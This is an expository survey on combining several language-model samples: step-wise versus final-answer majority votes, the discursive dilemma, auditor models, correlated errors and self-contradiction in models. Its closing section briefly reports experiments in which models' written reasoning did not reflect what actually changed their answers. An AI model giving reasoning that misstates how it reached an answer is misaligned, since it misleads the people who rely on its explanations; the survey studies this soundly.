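| | A | B | A and B |
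|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Person 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Person 3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

The averages obey the laws of probability because those laws involve only sums. For example, the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus that of B minus that of "A and B". If this holds for each person, it also holds for the averages. Gordienko and colleagues prove that, on most agendas of connected propositions, weighted averaging is the only rule that treats each proposition separately and preserves any certainty that all the voters could share. With equal weights, it is also anonymous. List and Pettit proved that no comparable rule exists for yes-or-no verdicts.

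Converting the averages into verdicts brings back the contradiction. If the group accepts every claim whose average probability is above one half, it accepts A and accepts B but rejects "A and B".

The same is true of ordinary vote counts. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the average is the share of samples that answer yes. In the original warranty case, the shares are two thirds for each condition and one third for coverage. These shares are consistent with each other because one third of the samples answer yes to both conditions. The inconsistency comes from rounding each share to yes or no.

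Philosophers know this problem from the *lottery paradox*, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one of them wins. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so it seems reasonable to believe of each one that it will lose. But together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which is false. The problem doesn't depend on disagreement, since even one person with coherent probabilities faces it.

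A higher threshold helps only if it rises with the number of tickets. The 1,000 claims that a ticket will lose, together with the claim that one will win, form a minimally inconsistent set with 1,001 members. The threshold that guarantees consistency is therefore 1,000/1,001, slightly more than 0.999, so no claim about an individual ticket passes.

A system that needs only one decision can avoid the paradox by turning only one probability into a yes-or-no judgment, which is a final-answer vote with an adjustable threshold. The company could keep its findings on the two conditions as probabilities and pay if the probability of coverage exceeds the threshold. It might set the threshold low if wrongly refusing a customer is worse than wrongly paying one.

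*A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* describes a way to convert average degrees of belief into a consistent set of judgments. It assumes that a conclusion deserves at least as much belief as the weakest premise in an argument for it, and raises the degrees of belief accordingly. Suppose the average beliefs are 0.70 in P, 0.55 in Q and 0.30 in their conjunction, so belief in the conjunction's negation is 0.70. P and that negation together imply not-Q, so belief in not-Q rises from 0.45 to 0.70. By the same rule, belief in the conjunction and belief in not-P both rise to 0.55. The method then compares each proposition with its negation and accepts the one with more belief, so it accepts P and not-Q and rejects the conjunction. In the three-judge case, every revised value is two thirds, so the method leaves all the questions undecided.

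Averages are also convenient when new evidence arrives, but only under certain conditions. If the three people learn that A is true, their average probability for B becomes 0.67 whether they update before or after averaging. If they learn that B is true instead, the two orders give 0.83 and 0.82 for A. Gordienko and colleagues prove that the order makes no difference if everyone gave the same probability to the claim that turned out to be true. Samples usually won't all give the same probability, so a company that receives a new document should consider running the samples again instead of updating its stored averages.

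### Letting a model read the samples

The rules above use only verdicts or probabilities, so they can't distinguish a careful argument from a careless one. A developer could instead have another model read all the samples and decide.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentAuditor, a system that arranges responses into a tree. It splits each response into steps and merges steps with similar meanings, so responses share a path until their reasoning diverges. At each fork, an auditor model reads the shared reasoning and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the branch with the better argument. Every complete path through the tree follows at least one response, so the auditor in effect selects a whole response.

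In one example, three responses calculate how many pizzas to buy. One adds slices from two kinds of pizza, although each kind is cut into a different number of slices, and another counts an extra guest. The auditor rejects each of these at the point of its mistake and keeps the third, which gives the correct answer.

The auditor receives the number of responses that support each branch, but its prompt instructs it to judge each branch by its reasoning rather than its popularity. Yang and colleagues also trained it on forks where one branch led to the correct answer and another to a wrong one. Across four systems of cooperating models and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate on average than a majority vote on the same responses.

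The next table shows the percentage of questions that each method got right on GSM8K and on AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems. The "majority wrong" columns include only questions for which at least one response was correct.

| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, majority wrong | AMC, majority right | AMC, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
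| Judge model that compares full responses | 89.6 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| Model that solves the problem again | 76.9 | 34.7 | 75.0 | 3.6 |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3 | 65.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

Merely adding a judge is not enough. The judge that compared full responses did worse on average than a majority vote in three of the four systems. AgentAuditor was also cheaper than this judge, using 973 tokens per question compared with 1,762, because it reads only the parts where the responses differ. (A majority vote needs no extra tokens at all.)

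These gains may not carry over to stronger models. Yang and colleagues used Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current leading models. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor added 3.3 to 4.1 points for the weakest of them but only 0.4 to 0.7 points for Qwen-7B, which already scored above 92 percent with a majority vote.

Choosing among responses cannot help if all of them are wrong. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, all three responses were wrong in 83.1 percent of the cases where the majority vote was wrong. On TriviaQA, the figure was 76.2 percent. AgentAuditor still improved accuracy from 29.8 to 34.2 percent on MuSiQue and from 59.9 to 63.4 percent on TriviaQA.

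Counting votes and reading the reasoning can work well together. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) compared a judge model's choice with a majority vote on the same candidates. The judge was 6.0 points more accurate when fewer than an eighth of the candidates were correct, and 7.9 points more accurate when between one eighth and five eighths were. But on questions where most candidates were correct, the majority vote was right more often than the judge's first choice. Weighting the vote counts by the judge's ranking was about 71 percent accurate, significantly better than a majority vote alone.

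A judge model also brings back dependence on order, a problem that vote counts don't have. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the order of the branches, the trained auditor changed its decision on 11.9 percent of the MuSiQue questions and 6.1 percent of the TriviaQA questions they tested. Accuracy hardly changed, but the decision on an individual customer's claim could still depend on which sample the auditor read first. Yang and colleagues also warn that a structured audit can look more reliable than a simple vote and lead people to trust it too much.

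## How often the votes disagree, and which one is then right

The choice between a step vote and a final-answer vote matters only when the two give different answers. Simple probability models show when to expect them to differ.

### The probability of a disagreement

List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, models a group that judges two premises, P and Q, and accepts the conclusion if and only if both are true. In the warranty case, P is "the fault appeared in time" and Q is "it was a manufacturing defect". A consistent voter has four options, and each voter takes them with fixed probabilities:

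- a: accept both premises, and so the conclusion
- b: accept only P
- c: accept only Q
- d: accept neither

A voter therefore accepts P with probability a + b, Q with probability a + c, and the conclusion with probability a. List assumes that the voters are independent of one another, an assumption that fits samples better than judges.

With an odd number of voters, the two votes disagree exactly when P and Q each have a majority but the conclusion doesn't. Vote shares converge to these probabilities as the number of voters grows, so a majority eventually accepts a proposition if its probability is above one half and rejects it if the probability is below one half. Disagreement therefore becomes certain in the long run if

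a + b > 1/2, a + c > 1/2 and a < 1/2,

and it vanishes if any one of these inequalities is reversed.

In the borderline case, all four options have probability 1/4, so three voters have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely combinations. The votes disagree only if one voter accepts both premises, one accepts only P and one accepts only Q. The three voters can fill these roles in six ways, so the probability of disagreement is 6/64, or about 9 percent. In a large group, the majorities on P and Q are like two independent fair coin tosses, so both are yes about a quarter of the time. Only about a quarter of the voters accept the conclusion, so it almost never gets a majority, and the probability of disagreement approaches 1/4 as the group grows.

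List also calculated the probability for less even distributions. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Accept both | Only P | Only Q | Neither | 3 voters | 31 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 9 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 26 | 25 | 25 | 24 | 10 | 29 | 34 | 54 |
| 30 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 11 | 50 | 71 | over 99 |
| 33 | 33 | 33 | 1 | 22 | 91 | over 99 | over 99 |
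| 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 | 12 | 52 | 58 | 74 |
| 51 | 20 | 20 | 9 | 12 | 44 | 42 | 26 |
| 55 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 13 | 28 | 16 | under 1 |

With three voters, the probability of disagreement is between 9 and 22 percent in every row, although the long-run results are completely different. A developer who draws three samples and sees a disagreement therefore learns little about whether it would persist with more samples. When a probability is close to one half, it also takes many voters to get near the long-run result. Raising the share that accepts both premises from 49 to 51 percent reverses that result, but with 31 voters it only lowers the probability of disagreement from 52 to 44 percent.

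There is little evidence about how often real electorates meet these conditions. List mentions a study of a 1990 referendum in California, where voters decided three related environmental proposals. Fewer than 6 percent of the sampled voters supported the combination that won, so it would presumably have lost if it had been put to a vote itself.

### Mixing models or prompts

A system may also put the question to several models, or word the prompt in several ways, so that the voters no longer share the same probabilities. In *The Semi-random Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes*, Liu and Xia (2022) let each voter have a different distribution from a given set, and study how high or low the probability of a contradiction can get depending on which distribution each voter has. Their theorem allows any number of premises, any rule linking them to the conclusion, and thresholds other than a bare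 majority. It still requires the voters' random variation to be independent, and every voter to have at least a small chance of holding each possible set of views.

As the group grows, the probability of a contradiction either is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n voters, or stays above some fixed level. It shrinks exponentially if, for example, each voter accepts both premises with probability 0.64 or 0.70 and divides the remaining probability equally among the other options. The 1/√n rate occurs in a special case where the conclusion repeats one premise and the system breaks ties differently for that premise and the conclusion. Only an exact tie can then cause a contradiction, and the probability of an exact tie shrinks at that rate. In the uniform case, the probability of a contradiction either is zero or stays above a fixed level, depending on the rule that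 links the premises to the conclusion.

The result in a large group depends on the average of the voters' distributions, so mixing models can make the two votes disagree even when they agree for each model alone. Suppose one model accepts P with probability 0.9 and Q with probability 0.3, another does the reverse, and each model's verdicts on P and Q are independent. With either model alone, the majority rejects one of the premises, and both ways of voting reject the conclusion. If the system draws half of its samples from each model, the average probability of accepting is 0.6 for each premise but only 0.27 for both together, so the step vote accepts the conclusion and the final-answer vote rejects it.

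### When both conditions are true

When the conclusion requires both premises, the two votes can disagree only if the step vote accepts the conclusion and the final-answer vote rejects it. The step vote is then right if both premises are true, and otherwise the final-answer vote is right.

*Competence* is the probability that one sample judges a given proposition correctly. Suppose both premises are true, competence is 0.7 on each, and whether a sample is right about one is independent of whether it is right about the other. A sample then accepts both, and so reaches the correct conclusion, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Because this is below one half, majority voting makes the final answer less reliable, even though it makes the verdict on each premise more reliable.

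| Samples | Step vote correct (%) | Final-answer vote correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.5 | 48.5 |
| 41 | 99.3 | 44.9 |
| 101 | over 99.9 | 42.0 |
| 1,001 | over 99.9 | 26.3 |

The final-answer vote declines slowly because 0.49 is so close to one half, but it declines all the way to zero. With k premises, a sample gets all of them right with probability pᵏ, where p is its competence on each. The final-answer vote therefore needs

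p > 2^(−1/k).

This is 0.71 for two premises, 0.79 for three, 0.93 for ten and 0.993 for a hundred. The step vote needs only p > 1/2 however many there are, which is why voting at every step could carry MAKER through a million moves. (The threshold for the final-answer vote is lower if the answer is open-ended and the wrong answers scatter.)

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that a sample's errors on the two premises are independent. List points out that if a sample is always right about both or wrong about both, the two votes never disagree. The final-answer vote can succeed with much less dependence than that. If r is the correlation between being right about P and being right about Q, a sample with competence 0.7 is right about both with probability 0.49 + 0.21r. This exceeds one half when r is above 0.048, and the final-answer vote then succeeds in the long run. With competence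 0.6, the probability is 0.36 + 0.24r, so r has to be above 0.58. A slight correlation is therefore enough to overturn the popular example with 0.7, and the case for the step vote is much stronger when competence is lower or the argument is longer.

### When a condition is false

Now suppose the fault appeared too late, but the customer's letter is misleading, so a sample accepts P with probability 0.6. There was a manufacturing defect, and a sample accepts Q with probability 0.8. If the verdicts on P and Q are independent, the samples divide as follows.

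| Judgment | Share of samples (%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 48 | Pay |
| Accept only P | 12 | Refuse |
| Accept only Q (correct) | 32 | Refuse |
| Accept neither | 8 | Refuse |

With many samples, the step vote accepts both conditions, which wrongly leads to payment. The final-answer vote is correctly against payment, by 52 to 48 percent. But only 32 percent of the samples refuse for the right reason. The other 20 percent wrongly deny that there was a defect, and without them the majority would favor payment. If the model got better at recognizing defects and accepted Q with probability 0.9, 54 percent of the samples would favor payment, and the final-answer vote would be wrong too.

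The step vote fails here because the samples' competence on P is only 0.4. List shows that if competence is above one half on both premises and at least one premise is false, both votes become almost certain to be right as the group grows. The final-answer vote approaches certainty faster because it is wrong only when a majority of samples accept both premises together, while the step vote is wrong whenever each premise has a majority, even if different samples make up the two majorities.

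The error reverses when one condition is enough. List's example is a court that has jurisdiction if either of two grounds applies. Suppose neither applies, and each judge is right about each ground with probability 0.7. A judge then rejects both grounds with probability 0.49 and finds jurisdiction with probability 0.51. A large court that votes on the outcome will wrongly find jurisdiction, while one that votes on each ground will correctly reject both.

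The two patterns can also combine. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, consider a conclusion that requires both "A or B" and "C or D". Suppose all four claims are false and competence is again 0.7 on each. A large group that votes on the four claims rejects them all and gets the right answer. If it votes on "A or B" and "C or D" instead, each passes with 51 percent support, and the group wrongly accepts the conclusion. Voting directly on the conclusion works better than voting on these two steps, because only about 26 percent support the conclusion and the group correctly rejects it.

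### Small numbers of samples

Most systems draw far fewer than a thousand samples, which makes the step vote's advantage smaller. Bovens and Rabinowicz assign each premise a prior probability of being true and calculate how often each procedure reaches the right conclusion. They find that the step vote is usually better, but the final-answer vote can do better when there are few voters, competence is low and the conclusion is seldom true. The table applies their formulas to premises that are each true half the time.

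| Competence | Samples | Step vote correct (%) | Final-answer vote correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 71 | 73 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 81 | 81 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 90 | 89 |
| 0.6 | 101 | 98 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 101 | over 99 | 86 |
| 0.8 | 101 | over 99 | over 99 |

The step vote and the answer vote perform almost equally well with three samples. With 101, the step vote performs much better unless the samples are competent enough for both votes to succeed.

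The two votes also differ in how often they make each kind of error, which overall accuracy doesn't show. With three samples and competence 0.7, the step vote approves 61.5 percent of valid claims and the final-answer vote approves 48.5 percent. But the step vote also approves 12.8 percent of invalid claims, compared with 8.3 percent for the final-answer vote. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) compares the procedures with ROC analysis, which measures the two kinds of error separately. A company that considers wrongful refusals worse than wrongful payments has a reason to prefer the step vote even where the two are equally accurate.

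A developer can do better than choosing one procedure in advance, because the size of the majorities carries information. If a premise is as likely to be true as false beforehand, and m more samples accept it than reject it, the probability that it is true is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵐ).

In the original three-sample warranty case, each condition leads by one vote, so each is true with probability p and both are true with probability p². At a competence of p = 0.7, the probability that both are true is 49 percent, just low enough that the company should refuse. At p = 0.8 it is 64 percent, and the company should pay. If each condition led by three votes, the probability at p = 0.7 would be 86 percent.

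The answer also depends on how common valid claims are. Suppose each condition holds in only 30 percent of claims and competence is 0.7. If "true" leads by one vote on each condition, there is a 25 percent chance that both conditions hold. If it leads by three votes on each, the chance is 71 percent. The developer needs estimates of competence and of these base rates, which could come from past claims with known outcomes. The calculation also assumes, as List's examples do, that a sample's verdicts are independent of each other.

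### Right answers for the right reasons

In the case of the misleading letter, the final-answer vote was right partly because of mistakes. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore distinguish reaching the correct conclusion from reaching it for the right reasons. A step vote is right for the right reasons if a majority is right about P and a majority, possibly a different one, is right about Q. A final-answer vote meets this standard only if the same majority is right about both. Whenever that happens, each premise also has a correct majority, so the step vote is always at least as good by this standard. With 41 samples and competence 0.7, the step vote is right for the right reasons 99.3 percent of the time and the final-answer vote 44.9 percent, whichever premises are true.

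How much this matters is partly a philosophical question. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that supporters of deliberative democracy care about collective knowledge, and that on the classical view, knowledge is true belief held for the right reasons. But reliabilists think a true belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a reliable method. On their view, a final-answer vote may sometimes be the better source of knowledge, because it is more reliable under some conditions.

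Lucky answers are a practical problem for a company because they may not carry over to the next case. Suppose another customer sends an equally misleading letter about the dates, but the defect is so obvious that every sample accepts it. The samples still accept P with probability 0.6, so 60 percent of them now vote to pay, and the final-answer vote makes the mistake it avoided before. A developer who had checked only the final answers in the earlier case would have had no warning.

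### When competence varies

Dietrich and List prove a more encouraging result about medians, which for yes-or-no questions are the same as majority verdicts. They assume that voters are independent, have the same distribution of judgments and are competent on every question in every situation. For a numerical estimate, a voter is competent if the probability of not guessing too low is above one half, and so is the probability of not guessing too high. As the group grows, the probability that the median is correct then rises towards one on every question. Since the true answers are consistent with one another, the chance that the medians contradict each other approaches zero.

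The theorem covers only cases in which competence on the premises is high enough, or the errors overlap enough, for competence on the conclusion to be above one half as well. It therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that a group with competence 0.7 is certain to contradict itself when both premises are true, because those voters accept the true conclusion with probability 0.49.

Dietrich and List call their own assumptions "very unrealistic". Differences in competence between voters are a minor problem, since average competence can be enough. The more serious problems are that people often share evidence or influence one another, so their errors are not independent, and that some situations are misleading enough to push competence below one half.

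Repeated samples from one model have the same distribution and are independent once the prompt is fixed, but anything misleading in the prompt and any blind spot in the model affects all of them. Their errors therefore look correlated over many questions, and on some questions competence is below one half, as it was on the hardest steps in LEAD's puzzles.

Dietrich and List have a weaker theorem for this situation. It requires only that competence of 1/2 + ε be at least as likely as competence of 1/2 − ε, for every ε above zero. Larger groups are then still more accurate, but their accuracy generally doesn't approach 100 percent. Suppose competence is 0.7 on 80 percent of questions and 0.3 on the rest. A single sample is right 62 percent of the time, a vote of three is right 67 percent of the time, and no vote, however large, is right more than 80 percent of the time.

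High agreement is no proof that a question belongs to the easy group. Althoubi cites measurements by Ding in which OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was wrong on 48 percent of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80 percent of its samples agreed. (Ding's data came from students' separate runs, without a record of the exact model version, so the figure is approximate.)

Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose. The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. In a simulation with the same individual error rates but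 independent errors, the majority was right about 94 percent of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent.

Kohli converts the average correlation φ̄ between the models' errors into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄).

Nine models (k = 9) with an average pairwise correlation of φ̄ = 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such models would equal only about 2.6 votes (1/0.391). More elaborate weighting schemes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the models were independent.

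Some of the shared errors may be due to the choice of questions. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed, and models may share a stricter or looser reading of such items without being plainly wrong. But the results were similar on two other sets of sentences and on a task of choosing the better of two responses. All these results concern single judgments, so they don't favor either way of voting on an argument. If nearly every sample accepts a false premise, it will pass the step vote, and the mistake will usually carry over into the final-answer vote too.

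Shared errors also affect how often the two votes disagree. The votes can't disagree when both premises have more than 75 percent support, so a lasting disagreement needs a premise with support between 50 and 75 percent. If a model's verdicts on most questions are nearly unanimous, rightly or wrongly, its two votes will rarely differ. Average competence isn't enough to predict how often they will. A model that is right about each premise 70 percent of the time may have a probability of 0.7 on every question, or may always be right on 70 percent of questions and always wrong on the rest. Its votes often disagree in the first case and never in the second.

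### Counting disagreements in real samples

No one appears to have published a count of how often a majority vote on each step disagrees with a majority vote on the answer over the same model samples. Liu and Xia attribute the similar gap for human groups to a lack of data, since courts and similar bodies decide few cases and often keep their votes private.

The closest results come from *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Its system draws three samples from each of four small open models, extracts the steps from each sample, merges equivalent steps and gives each a weight. A basic fact's weight is the share of samples that contain it. A later step's weight is the share of samples that contain that step, multiplied by the average weight of the premises in its best-supported justification. The system returns the answer with the highest weight.

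They compared this with a final-answer vote on the same samples, using 1,619 questions from law, science, medicine, logic and short stories, with three runs of each. In 4,857 comparisons, only the weighted steps were right 110 times and only the vote was right 91 times. The methods differed in correctness about 4 percent of the time, and their accuracies, 69.4 percent for the steps and 69.0 percent for the vote, were too close to show which was better. When all 12 samples came from a single model, only the weighted steps were right in 101 cases and only the vote in 72. The methods differed in under 3 percent of cases, but the steps' advantage was statistically significant.

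The changes came mostly in close votes. On the 5.3 percent of questions where the vote was tied, the weighted steps gave the right answer 49.4 percent of the time, compared with 40.9 percent for a random choice. In one tax case, the samples split six to six. Both sides started from the same facts, but the wrong answer relied on a miscalculation that appeared in only two samples. The steps helped most on questions that required expert knowledge, where correct samples tended to cite the same rules. They gave no advantage on the stories, where correct samples reasoned in different ways.

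These counts can't replace the missing ones because the method isn't a step vote. It multiplies an answer's weight by the share of samples that gave it, so the final-answer vote still affects the result. It also averages the support for the premises instead of requiring a majority for each, and it can't distinguish a sample that rejects a step from one that never mentions it. Parulekar and colleagues also leave out cases in which the two methods gave different wrong answers. The result is better evidence that information about steps can help in close votes than evidence of how often the dilemma occurs.

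A direct experiment would be fairly simple. It needs cases in which a rule sets the conditions and the correct verdict on each condition is known, such as tax or warranty claims written for the test. The model would write out its reasoning for each case, then give a verdict on every condition and on the conclusion. The test should include the written reasoning because Bahuguna suggests that the variation voting exploits lies in which chain of reasoning a model happens to write. A prompt that asked only for verdicts might produce much less disagreement.

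With 41 samples per case, the researchers could count how often the two votes differ, and draw smaller groups from the same samples to see how that rate changes with group size. They could also measure the correlation between a sample's errors on different conditions, which much of the theory depends on. If the votes differed in 3 percent of cases, 4,000 cases would yield about 120 disagreements, enough to estimate to within about nine percentage points how often each method is right when they disagree. This would take 164,000 responses, roughly twice as many as Althoubi collected.

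The researchers would have to choose the mix of valid and invalid claims carefully. When a claim needs every condition to hold, the step vote is right whenever the two votes disagree over a valid claim and wrong whenever they disagree over an invalid one. A test set with mostly valid claims would therefore favor the step vote, and one with mostly invalid claims would favor the final-answer vote, even if the model judged each condition equally well in both sets. Reporting results separately for valid and invalid claims would let a company apply the findings to its own mix of claims.

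## Whether samples are consistent and their written steps can be trusted

In the discursive dilemma, each voter is consistent. A step vote also assumes that a sample's written steps are judgments the model made, not reasons it added after settling on an answer. Language model samples may not meet either condition.

### A dilemma inside one model

A language model learns from text written by many people who disagree. If it absorbs each claim in proportion to how many writers make it, its judgments may contradict one another even if each writer is consistent. The discursive dilemma would then arise inside a single model, before anyone draws a sample.

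*Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (Betz and Richardson, 2022) proposes that language models of the time contradicted themselves because they combined the judgments of many writers claim by claim. XLM-RoBERTa, for instance, put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. A majority vote on each claim can produce this contradiction with only three writers, even if each writer is consistent.

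| | Order from north to south | Warsaw north of Berlin? | Berlin north of Paris? | Paris north of Warsaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer 1 | Warsaw, Berlin, Paris | yes | yes | no |
| Writer 2 | Berlin, Paris, Warsaw | no | yes | yes |
| Writer 3 | Paris, Warsaw, Berlin | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | No possible order | yes | yes | yes |

To test the idea, Betz and Richardson simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author ranked some of 200 items, as one might rank tennis players by height, and wrote only sentences that agreed with this ranking. The sentences were in an artificial language with two relations, equivalent to "is taller than" and "is shorter than". The texts often included short arguments, such as that a is taller than b and b is taller than c, so a is taller than c. In half the societies, authors compared only items close together in their ranking. Each society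 produced 101,000 texts, on which Betz and Richardson trained a separate small model.

They then hid the relation in a sentence and treated the probability that the model gave to "is taller than" as its degree of belief. They compared this with the share of authors who accepted the sentence, counting an author who could not express a view as half a vote. The typical gap was 10 to 16 percentage points where more than two thirds of the authors could express a view. Where none could, the vote share was exactly 50 percent and the typical gap was 34 to 44 points, so the models were often nearly certain about comparisons that nobody had written down.

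The test for contradictions used sets of three statements that cannot all be true. If the degrees of belief are x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃, the set violates the transitivity constraint when

x₁ + x₂ > 1.

In the example of the three cities, each statement has two thirds of the votes, so the two lowest values add up to 4/3 and violate the constraint. Some models violated up to a fifth of the constraints tested. Models whose authors' vote shares violated more constraints tended to violate more themselves (r = 0.54). Betz and Richardson conclude that the models run into discursive dilemmas because they form beliefs according to vote shares.

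The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive but limited. With a correlation of 0.54, violations in the vote shares account for only about 29 percent of the variation among models. The confident beliefs about comparisons that nobody made could also cause contradictions. The smallest societies had five authors. A society with a single author would have helped separate the two causes, because any contradiction there would come from imperfect learning.

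The test also flags beliefs that would not lead to contradictory verdicts. Degrees of belief of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 violate the constraint, but a model that accepts every statement above 0.5 would consistently reject the first and accept the other two. The laws of probability require only that the three values add up to no more than 2, and these add up to 1.9. As with averaged probabilities, much of the inconsistency arises when the numbers are converted into yes-or-no verdicts.

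Betz and Richardson also tried to remove the contradictions. They drew on reflective equilibrium, an idea associated with the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, which holds that people justify their beliefs by adjusting them until they fit together. At each of 600 steps, the model continued sentences to which it gave a high probability, then trained on the best-scoring results. In one group, with 15 authors who disagreed strongly and compared only nearby items, violations fell from about 15 percent to under 4 percent. More training on the authors' texts brought no comparable improvement.

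The proposed explanation is that the model had learned to write arguments as well as claims. Its texts drew conclusions from earlier sentences, and training on those texts raised the probability of conclusions that the model had sometimes considered unlikely. However, the simulated world had no true ranking, so the experiment could not show whether the beliefs became more accurate as well as more consistent.

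The language in Betz and Richardson's study had no compound sentences or quantifiers such as "all" and "some". They hypothesize that the same mechanism causes contradictions in ordinary models, but say that only systematic tests of those models and their training data could show whether it does.

Even if the hypothesis is right, individual samples may be consistent. Vote shares converge to the model's probabilities as the number of samples grows, so contradictory probabilities of this kind resemble the result of a propositionwise majority over very many samples. Suppose a model gives each of the three statements about the cities a probability of two thirds. If it imitates one of the three writers throughout each sample, every sample is consistent. If it decides each comparison independently, it accepts all three with probability 8/27 and rejects all three with probability 1/27, so a third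 of its samples are inconsistent. Each claim has the same probability in both cases.

### Consistency in later models

Later studies have found that stronger models contradict themselves less on simple tasks, but still do so. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two items came first, drawing the pairs from sets of 20 dated items. (They use "self-consistent" to mean free of contradiction, not for the voting method.) They estimated the share of answers one would have to reverse to get a single consistent order. This was 1 to 10 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 4 to 15 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini, depending on the set, but 23 to 84 percent for models with 7 to 16 billion parameters.

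Lin and colleagues also repaired the answers by reversing the fewest needed to produce a consistent order. This is close to the distance rule, but applied to one inconsistent voter instead of several who disagree. When a model had made few mistakes, the repair could recover the true order.

Rewording a question can also produce contradictory answers. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 simple logic questions and made four variants of each, for example by adding a double negation or replacing "if it is raining, the ground is wet" with "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". They tested language models on these questions in April 2026.

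| Model | Original question correct (%) | All five versions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9 | 86.6 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 |

More reasoning did not help GPT-5.4 overall because it improved results on one type of question and worsened them on another. On questions with nested negations, the share of families with all five answers correct rose from 50 to 94 percent. On questions about "all" and "some", it fell from 92 to 20 percent because the model wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions. A developer who votes over reworded prompts should therefore not assume that every version puts the same question to the model.

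Larger models are not always more consistent either, at least before developers train them to follow instructions. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested models without this training, with up to 14 billion parameters. One test checked whether a model that accepts "a golden retriever is a dog" and "every dog is a mammal" also accepts "a golden retriever is a mammal". Among Google's Gemma-3 models, the share of examples on which the model did better than chance fell from 81.0 percent for the smallest to 40.4 percent for the largest.

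Richardson and colleagues warn that this does not make the larger models worse reasoners. On a related test, larger models assigned relatively more probability to specific facts than to the broader facts that follow from them. But a word's probability partly reflects what people usually write, and people rarely describe a golden retriever as a mammal. The method adjusts for this, though it's hard to know whether it does so fully.

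These studies compare a model's answers to different questions, whereas a vote over samples depends on whether a single response contradicts itself. A model may be more consistent within one response, because it generates each verdict from text that includes its earlier ones, but it can still contradict itself.

### When a sample's steps contradict its answer

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) gives an example of such a slip. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. In a vote of five samples, one correctly works out that she sold 24 in May but then adds 48 and 24 and gets 62. The other four answer 72.

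The final-answer vote counts this sample as a vote for 62 and ignores its correct steps. The step vote counts its 48 and its 24, and a program adds the winning numbers, so the sample's addition error has no effect. If the sample had instead written that half of 48 is 26 and still given the total as 72, the mistake would count in the step vote but not in the final-answer vote. The distance rule can use the sample in either case because it requires only the chosen set to be consistent. A rule that adopts the most common set has to leave the sample out, since otherwise an inconsistent set could win.

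Inconsistent samples can also break some guarantees that hold for consistent voters. Requiring a high enough supermajority normally rules out contradictions. But if the verdicts in every warranty sample are that the fault appeared in time, that it was a manufacturing defect, and that the claim should not be paid, even a unanimity rule accepts the contradiction. The distance rule would return a consistent set, but three sets would tie, because reversing any one of the three verdicts removes the contradiction.

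For a warranty claim, a program can find inconsistent samples by applying the terms to each sample's verdicts, but the developer must decide what to do with them. Of nine samples, for example, four might accept both conditions and pay, two might reject a condition and refuse, and three might inconsistently accept both conditions but refuse.

| Treatment of the three inconsistent samples | Votes to pay | Votes to refuse |
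|---|---|---|
| Count their answers | 4 | 5 |
| Discard them | 4 | 2 |
| Recalculate their answers from their steps | 7 | 2 |

Recalculating the answer from the steps makes sense if the samples judged the conditions carefully and made a mistake only in the final answer. It makes less sense if something else led the model to refuse and it wrote about the conditions afterward. For example, the letter may have mentioned that the customer had opened the machine, and the developer may have forgotten to include that exclusion among the conditions. The refusals would then be better evidence of the correct answer than the steps.

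### Whether the steps led to the answer

Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Mehta cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which reordering the options or suggesting a wrong answer changed what models chose, but the models' written reasoning didn't reflect the change.

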